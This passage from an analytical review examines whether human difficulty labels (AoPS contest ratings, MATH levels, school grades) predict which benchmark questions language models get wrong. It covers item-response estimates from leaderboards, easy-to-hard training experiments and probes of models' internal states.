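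A separate problem is that Epoch's grouping differs from the AoPS descriptions where the two scales meet, although Epoch calls it highly consistent with them. AoPS Wiki puts the easier first and fourth problems of the USAMO and IMO at 6, alongside the end of the AIME, and only extremely hard first and fourth problems at 7. Epoch puts every olympiad problem that Chen rates from 5 to 15 at 7. By that rule, 49 of the 50 first and fourth problems in the IMO papers from 2000 to 2024 would get a 7, and the other would get an 8.

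As a result, every problem rated 6 or below has a whole-number answer, and every problem rated 7 or above requires a proof. A drop in a model's score between 6 and 7 could come entirely from the change of format. GPT-5 scored above 67% at both ratings, so there was no obvious drop in 2025. But the two scores are hard to compare, because an AIME answer is either right or wrong, while a proof can earn some of its seven points. A scale that kept AoPS's overlap would have allowed a comparison of the two formats at the same rating.

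### Omni-MATH and ratings by a language model

The AoPS ratings cover only the contests that volunteers have listed. In *OMNI-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) extended them to a benchmark of 4,428 contest problems from around the world. They gave each problem from a listed contest the AoPS rating for its place in that contest. For each problem from an unlisted contest, they showed GPT-4o example problems with their AoPS ratings and asked it to rate the new one.

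To check the result, Gao and colleagues compared the difficulty of whole contests with five tiers they had drawn up earlier, and found close agreement. They had based the tiers partly on the same AoPS page, so agreement was likely from the start. The check also covers only whole contests, while the ratings are supposed to apply to individual problems. GPT-4o could have ranked the contests perfectly by recognizing their styles and still been unable to tell an easy problem from a hard one within the same contest.

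A better check would have GPT-4o rate AMC and AIME problems without seeing their source, and compare its ratings with MAA's percentages. The two might not agree well. Ding and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which of two questions was harder, on datasets of arithmetic, school science and common sense, and concluded that it was not a very reliable substitute for people.

Models' scores on Omni-MATH follow the ratings only roughly. Gao and colleagues report accuracy for four bands:

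| Model | Ratings 1–3 (%) | Ratings 3–5 (%) | Ratings 5–7 (%) | Ratings 7–10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 53.1 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 25.0 | 21.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 71.0 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| o1-mini | 82.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 | 42.7 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 43 points from the lowest difficulty band to the second, but by only three points from the second to the third. Mathstral did better on problems rated 5 to 7 than on those rated 3 to 5. The middle ratings may be wrong, or the answers to problems in the upper bands may be easier to guess.

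The second explanation is plausible because Omni-MATH uses GPT-4o to compare the final answer with a reference answer, not to grade the proof. An olympiad problem's rating, however, reflects how hard the answer is to prove. Problem 2 of the 2017 IMO asks for all functions that satisfy a certain equation. Chen reports that students received one point for stating the simplest solution and at least one of the other two. A benchmark that checks only final answers would give full credit for listing all three solutions. Its "olympiad-level" problems can therefore be much easier than the same problems at an olympiad, and a model could do well on them without being able to write a correct proof.

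### Whole datasets as rungs

Some researchers treat entire datasets as difficulty levels, with GSM8K's arithmetic word problems as easy and AMC and AIME problems as hard. Gao and colleagues similarly compare models across GSM8K, MATH and Omni-MATH. Average scores fall from one dataset to the next, and the AIME is clearly harder than primary school arithmetic, but the datasets also differ in many other ways, including question style and how long their answers have been public.

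The subjects differ too, as they do between MMLU's levels. GSM8K tests arithmetic in everyday settings, while the contests include geometry, number theory and counting problems. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini solved 68% of the algebra problems and 38% of the discrete mathematics problems, which include counting. Gao and colleagues suspect that models see less discrete mathematics in training. If so, scores on a hard tier with many counting problems would be lower partly because models had less training on that topic.

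Benchmarks at different levels of the ladder also provide very different amounts of evidence. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, while the two versions of the AIME together have 30 a year. At 50% accuracy, the standard error on 30 problems is about nine percentage points, so a difference of three or four correct answers between two models may be due to chance.

Finally, treating a whole dataset as one difficulty level ignores the overlap between levels that the AoPS ratings show. AoPS Wiki rates most traditional school word problems 1, the same as many of the first ten problems of an AMC 10. The cupcake problem would fit easily into GSM8K, yet an experiment that treats all AMC problems as hard would count a correct answer to it as success on a hard problem. Researchers can avoid this by choosing AMC problems by their number on the test or, where MAA has published the figures, by the share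 of students who solved them.

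## Do the labels predict which questions models get wrong?

Average accuracy usually falls as a difficulty label rises, but an average doesn't show how many individual questions follow the pattern. Kordi and colleagues checked this question by question, using the answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets. They found that human labels were mostly poor predictors of which questions the models missed. However, their data didn't include ARC's Easy set or four of the five MATH levels, and studies of contest problems have found closer agreement between labels and model errors.

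### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues took records of right and wrong answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. They then applied the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter or Rasch model, which is the Alcumus formula with models in place of students:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

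A model with an ability of 1 has a 12% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 3, because 1/(1 + e²) is about 0.12. Its chance on a question with a difficulty of −1 is 88%.

When every model has answered every question, this method ranks questions in the same order as a count of the models that missed each one, so a "hard" question is one that most models on the leaderboard got wrong. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty and split them into ten equal bins, numbered from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest).

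They also tried versions of the formula with more parameters, such as an allowance for guessing, but these gave strange results. One version placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale. When they fitted the simple version to a random quarter of the models, the new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.998 with the original. This is a fairly weak test of stability, because a random quarter of a leaderboard contains the same kinds of models as the rest. A better test used two newer Qwen3 models that were left out of the estimates. Their accuracy also fell from the easiest bins to the hardest.

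Kordi and colleagues then used rank correlation to compare this difficulty with human labels. In ARC, school grade and the other human ratings all had weak positive correlations with it. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the correlations with education level and other human measures were mostly near zero or negative. Across all the datasets, most correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3.

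The strongest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. But each measure had a negative correlation in another dataset, −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro.

The GSM8K figure is based on the same label that Hase and colleagues used, and they saw the clearest loss of accuracy from easy examples on that dataset. We would expect this if their near-perfect results on ARC and MMLU came partly from labels that barely separated the questions. But one dataset can't establish that, and GSM8K also differs from the others in requiring written-out calculations.

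A high school question from MMLU-Pro illustrates the disagreement. It asks how many voters a pollster must survey for a 95% confidence interval with a margin of error of at most 2.5%. The standard formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025², or 1,536.64, so the answer is 1,537. The options also include 1,536, which a careless solver would get by rounding down. The question is in the hardest bin, and Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both missed it.

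One college question in the easiest bin asks what type of enzyme moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another. The answer is a transferase, a name that nearly describes what the enzyme does. Kordi and colleagues chose such examples because they conflict with the labels, so the examples don't show how common such conflicts are. The examples are consistent with earlier evidence that GPT-3 did badly at calculation regardless of education level.

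### The questions behind the estimates

The study's ARC data contain 1,170 questions, and the Challenge test set has 1,172. *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, Hugging Face's documentation for the older leaderboard, lists the ARC task as "arc-challenge", which confirms that the data come from the Challenge set. The study therefore can't show whether Challenge questions are harder for models than Easy ones. It can test whether grade labels predict model errors, but only on questions that both of Clark and colleagues' filter programs answered incorrectly. This filtering removes many of the questions that models find easiest, and a narrower range of difficulty usually lowers a correlation.

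Some ARC questions may also rank as hard for models because of the test format, which a school grade could not have predicted. The leaderboard's accuracy measure adjusts for the length of each option, which implies that the test scored the options separately instead of showing them together. Borchmann estimated that almost a third of Challenge questions can hardly be answered that way. The third-grade question about the rolling ball, which is in the hardest bin, may be an example. Its correct option, "It moves faster in the same direction it was moving", is a less natural sentence than the wrong option "It stops moving".

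The study provides no evidence about whether MATH levels predict which problems models get wrong, because all 1,324 of its MATH problems are Level 5. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* gives the same count for the Level 5 problems in the test set. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* states that the leaderboard kept only Level 5, and Kordi and colleagues say the same in an appendix.

Kordi and colleagues provide evidence about how much difficulty can vary within one level. They divided Level 5 into ten bins of about 132 problems each. The two Qwen3 models also did worse on the harder bins, so the differences within Level 5 are real for models outside the original sample. The division alone would not show this, because any set of problems can be split into ten bins.

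Some of that variation may come from marking, however. The leaderboard required answers in a very specific format. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* describes the original mathematics marking as broken and reports that the company re-evaluated 3,751 models with a better program. In any records from before that correction, problems whose answers are awkward to write down would look harder. This may partly explain the high correlation with answer length, since a long expression can be written in more ways than a whole number.

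### Group averages and single questions

Kordi and colleagues' weak correlations seem to conflict with the finding by Hase and colleagues that accuracy fell on harder questions under every label. A simple example shows that both can be true. Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 easy questions correctly and 70% of 500 hard ones. The ten-point difference is large enough that nobody would put it down to chance. The correlation between a question's label and whether the model answers it correctly is

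(0.80 − 0.70) × 0.5 / √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.12

Here 0.5 is the standard deviation of a label that splits the questions in half, and the square root is the standard deviation of the model's results, which average 75%.

A correlation of 0.12 is almost useless for predicting single answers. Whether a question is labeled easy or hard, the best guess is that the model will get it right. Overall, that guess is wrong 25% of the time, the same as without the label. If we draw one easy and one hard question at random, the model gets only the easy one right 24% of the time and only the hard one right 14% of the time. In the remaining 62% of pairs, it gets both right or both wrong.

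The table shows the same calculation for results from the two easy-to-hard experiments, adjusted for group size. The ARC and MMLU results are for Llama 2 70B without examples, and the MATH results are for Llemma 7b after training on Levels 1 to 3. The values in the last column are negative because the models answer fewer of the harder questions correctly, but the minus signs are omitted.

| Easier group | Harder group | Correct, easier (%) | Correct, harder (%) | Correlation |
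|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high school | MMLU college | 52.2 | 48.3 | 0.04 |
| ARC grades 3–5 | ARC grade 8 | 88.9 | 83.1 | 0.08 |
| MATH Levels 1–3 | MATH Levels 4–5 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 0.32 |

Education level and school grade put models' average scores in the right order, but they barely predict whether a model will get a particular question wrong. The MATH levels predict this considerably better. These results come from different models, and the correlation depends partly on the model, since one that solves nearly every question makes few errors for any label to predict. Still, the gap between correlations of 0.08 and 0.32 is a reason not to extend Kordi and colleagues' conclusion about human labels to the MATH levels, which they couldn't test.

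All of these figures come from one model's answers, which include lucky guesses and slips. Luck has less effect on a difficulty estimate based on thousands of models, so a label should correlate more strongly with that kind of estimate. In the invented example, suppose the difficulties in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 on the IRT scale. The same ten-point gap then corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.2, still in the range Kordi and colleagues consider weak.

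### Training on one bin at a time

Kordi and colleagues also used their bins for training. They took seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. They trained each model on a single bin, tested it on the other nine, and compared its scores with its scores before this training.

The models improved mainly on bins close in difficulty to the one they had trained on, and some did worse than before training on bins that were much easier or harder. On MMLU-Pro, for example, training Qwen2.5 14B on the easiest bin improved its results on nearby bins, but the benefit quickly disappeared from bin 5 upwards. On BBH, a collection of tasks that were hard for earlier language models, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions.

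Results on the other datasets were less regular. Training on ARC made almost no difference on any bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalized moderately well across bins, while the Llama models mostly did not.

Kordi and colleagues present these results as a direct challenge to the claim that easy training data can recover performance on hard tasks, but their experiment differs from Hase and colleagues' in several ways.

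| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the difficulty labels | Mainly people | The answers of thousands of models |
| Groups | Easy and hard, usually with a gap between | Ten adjoining bins |
| Main model | Llama 2 70B, trained only to continue text | Qwen2.5 14B, trained to follow instructions |
| Training | Ten examples in the prompt, or light training on 160 questions | Training of all the model's weights on one bin, five times over |
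| Comparison | The same model given hard examples | The same model before training |

The last difference can change the conclusion. Hase and colleagues measure what share of the benefit of hard data easy data can provide, while Kordi and colleagues test whether easy data provides any benefit at all. If a model already answers questions as well as it can, neither kind of data will help, and Kordi and colleagues would find no generalization even though easy data was exactly as good as hard data. Their ARC results look like this, since training on the hard bins helped no more than training on the easy ones.

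They also have no ceiling of the kind Hase and colleagues used. They left out results for training and testing on bin 9, because the model would have been tested on the same questions it trained on. The closest substitute is training on a neighbouring bin. The general pattern on MMLU-Pro suggests that training on bin 8 helps on bin 9 and training on bin 0 does not. Where this holds, easy data is worse training data for bin 9.

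The labels probably explain part of the disagreement, because human labels might have left the two groups in the earlier study too similar, but two results suggest that they don't explain all of it. Hase and colleagues' measure based on smaller models separated the questions sharply, yet easy examples still worked nearly as well as hard ones. Ding and colleagues found that training helped most on questions of similar difficulty, even with ratings based on students' results. Ding and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues both fine-tuned models that could already follow instructions, while Hase and colleagues mainly prompted a model that couldn't, using a few examples. The method and the type of model may therefore matter as much as the source of the labels.

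Neighbouring bins may also be similar in ways other than difficulty. BBH combines 23 kinds of task, from evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" to recommending films. If one kind of task is easy for most models and another is hard, questions of the same kind will tend to fall in the same few bins. A model trained on one bin would then do better on nearby bins because it had been trained on the same kinds of task. Kordi and colleagues could test this by repeating the experiment within a single BBH task, although the bins would be very small.

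Small bins are already a problem in some of the datasets. A bin contains about 1,200 questions in MMLU-Pro, but 117 in ARC and 76 in MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because bins of fewer than 55 questions seemed too small for the models to learn from, and MuSR's bins are not much larger.

Fine-tuning can also lower a model's scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues first trained on MATH's own solutions, every model got worse, so they replaced those solutions with correct ones that the models had written. They also limited answers to 256 tokens, which is short for a Level 5 solution, so a model could gain or lose points on MATH just because training had changed the length of its answers.

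The decline with distance is still the most useful result for judging easy-to-hard experiments, because it appeared across several datasets and both model families. It agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that third-grade examples helped less than high school ones on college questions. But it doesn't show how far human supervision can reach, because the hardest bin for models includes questions that people find easy, such as the one about the rolling ball.

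### Contest ratings and the solutions models write

Math contest labels seem to match models' results better than school labels do, at least over a wide range of difficulty. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 problems from Omni-MATH and 1,000 from HARP, a benchmark of American contest problems with six difficulty levels. Both benchmarks take their difficulty scale from AoPS, although GPT-4o supplied some of Omni-MATH's ratings.

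They recorded whether each answer was correct, how long the solution was, and how confident the model was. Their best measure of confidence was the probability of the least likely token in the solution. The strongest of these measures correlated with the difficulty label at about 0.35 to 0.40. The table shows how much of the variation in the labels each measure explains in their regressions.

| Measure | HARP (%) | Omni-MATH (%) |
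|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is correct | 13.5 | 4.7 |
| Length of the model's solution | 17.5 | 6.4 |
| Probability of the least likely token | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Length of the problem | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| All measures together | 30.2 | 18.4 |

The size of the correlation is the square root of such a share, so the correlation between the label and a correct answer was about 0.37 in HARP and 0.22 in Omni-MATH. The HARP figure is close to the 0.32 calculated above for MATH. Solution length correlated with the labels slightly more strongly than correctness did. In Omni-MATH, problem length, which can be measured without running a model, correlated with the labels more strongly than either.

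The agreement disappeared on the hardest problems. Helzerman and colleagues collected 360 problems from the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian university students. AoPS rates these problems 7, 8 or 9, and human scores on them had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings. The ratings' correlations with the models' solution length and confidence were below 0.10. The models' average accuracy was also about the same at all three ratings, so this isn't another case where variation among single questions hides a real difference between groups.

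Several things could explain why the correlation is weaker for models than for people. Three neighbouring ratings cover a much narrower range than a whole benchmark, which makes any correlation harder to detect, though the one for people was still high. Human scores also combine the results of many contestants, while each model's result was a single right or wrong answer. Part of the 0.80 correlation for people may come from the order of the questions on the paper, which affects both the AoPS ratings and the students' scores.

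The models were also graded differently from Putnam contestants, who must write proofs. Helzerman and colleagues used Omni-Judge, a program that checks whether a solution reaches the reference answer. It agrees with human markers 86% of the time. The models may also have seen solutions to old Putnam problems during training, which would help with hard and easy problems alike. Helzerman and colleagues conclude that what models find hard aligns poorly with what people find hard, but it remains unclear whether Putnam problems differ in difficulty for models or only for people who have to prove the result.

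Another experiment casts some doubt on the labels themselves. Helzerman and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text, to predict a problem's level from the problem and a human solution. On balanced samples with six levels, guessing would be right 17% of the time. A classifier trained on HARP predicted the correct level for 37% of Omni-MATH problems, and one trained on Omni-MATH did so for 29% of HARP problems. Classifiers did clearly better on the benchmark they had trained on. If "level 4" described the same kind of problem in both benchmarks, we would expect a classifier trained on one to be more accurate on the other.

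### Reading difficulty from a model's internal state

The highest correlations come from research on whether a model's internal state contains information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) trained linear probes on up to 60 models. Each probe predicts a problem's difficulty from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, recorded after the model has read the problem but before it writes a solution.

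They used difficulty scores from Ding and colleagues and took 500 problems from each dataset. They trained each probe on 400 problems and tested it on the other 100, then rotated the groups until every problem had been in a test. The best rank correlations were:

| Problems | Source of the difficulty scores | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AMC, AIME and HMMT | Students' results | 0.88 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Contestants' results | 0.81 |
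| GSM8K | Language models' results | 0.58 |

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty more clearly than difficulty for other models, but they tested the two on different kinds of problems. The dataset with human difficulty scores ranges from simple AMC questions to problems from a university-run tournament, so a probe could rank them fairly well just by recognizing which contest each came from. GSM8K contains only arithmetic word problems in a similar style, which give a probe far fewer cues of this kind. A fair comparison would use the same problems for both kinds of difficulty.

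The results for small models support this suspicion. The weakest probe on the contest problems used a model with only half a billion parameters and still reached a correlation of 0.82. That model can presumably solve very few AIME problems, so its internal state is unlikely to reflect which ones it could solve. The probe more plausibly relies on a problem's wording and topic. A test within a single contest, such as the AMC 10, would show how much of the correlation remains when the probe can't use differences between contests.

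These correlations also measure something different from what Kordi and colleagues studied. A probe shows that information about human difficulty is available inside the model, but the model may still get the difficult problems right, just as an experienced teacher can predict which questions a class will find hard and answer all of them.

Lugoloobi and Russell provide some evidence that human difficulty labels are connected to model performance. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on MATH problems from Level 3 upwards, which raised its score on MATH-500 from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. Versions of the model with a more accurate probe for human difficulty tended to score higher, after allowing for the number of training steps. For difficulty based on models' results, the relationship was slightly negative. They had the computing power for only one run, so it isn't clear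 whether another would show the same pattern.

As the model worked, they also pushed its internal state in the direction that the probe associated with easy problems. Its accuracy improved, and its solutions became shorter and contained more computer code. In one example, the unaltered model repeated a single meaningless word until it ran out of space, while the altered one found the answer. The direction therefore affects how the model writes, but it may have helped mainly by preventing such breakdowns, in which case we would learn little about difficulty from the result.

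### Using models to predict what students find hard

If models and people got the same questions wrong, models could replace the expensive trials that exam boards run on new questions. Asking a model directly how hard a question is doesn't seem to work. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared estimates from more than 20 models with real students' results in medicine, English and mathematics, and found hardly any agreement. They conclude that being good at solving problems does not imply understanding what people struggle with, and that models also fail to predict their own limitations.

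Having models imitate students works much better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had open models play a class of students answering multiple-choice mathematics questions from an American national assessment. The difficulty estimated from these simulated classes correlated with real difficulty at up to 0.75 in fourth grade, 0.76 in eighth grade and 0.82 in twelfth grade. These are the best results from several set-ups, so the correlations might be lower on new questions. But each comparison used questions from a single grade, so the simulations picked up differences in difficulty that a grade label can't show.

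Acquaye and colleagues also found that Gemma, the weakest of their models at mathematics, predicted students' difficulties better than the stronger Llama and Qwen models. This may be because strong models make too few mistakes to resemble a real class, even when they imitate weak students.
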